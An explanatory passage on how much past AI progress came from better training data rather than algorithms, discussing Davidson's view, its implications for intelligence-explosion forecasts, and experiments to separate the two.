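### How much of past progress was better data

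The estimates behind r treat progress as better algorithms and measure it by how much less computing developers need for the same performance. Davidson thinks it "quite plausible" that a large fraction of this measured progress came from better data, but he gives no measurement of the share.

If he is right, past progress should carry over unusually well, as Olmo 3's midtraining data did to Olmo Hybrid. Once a developer adds a good dataset to its pretraining or midtraining mix, every later base model can benefit from it, and d for that improvement may be close to zero.

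The same view makes future progress harder to predict. Improvements from filtering the internet and hiring experts depended on a supply of human knowledge, and forecasts that extend the trend assume that something equally productive will replace it. However, developers have already moved towards the best human data in many fields, and Davidson notes that the effect may be small if software progress hasn't slowed in those fields. The difficulty may even have been rising gradually and already be part of the trend, so that progress would be faster than forecast once models had passed the human level. He considers a gradual rise less likely than a single slowdown at that point.

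Experiments could settle some of this. The summary of the Effective Altruism Forum post proposes isolating the role of data and assigning computing budgets at random. One way to isolate the role of data would be to train models of equal size on all four combinations of old and new methods with old and new data. Repeating the experiment on the next base model would also show how much of the gains from methods and from data carried over, which forecasters of an intelligence explosion currently have to assume.
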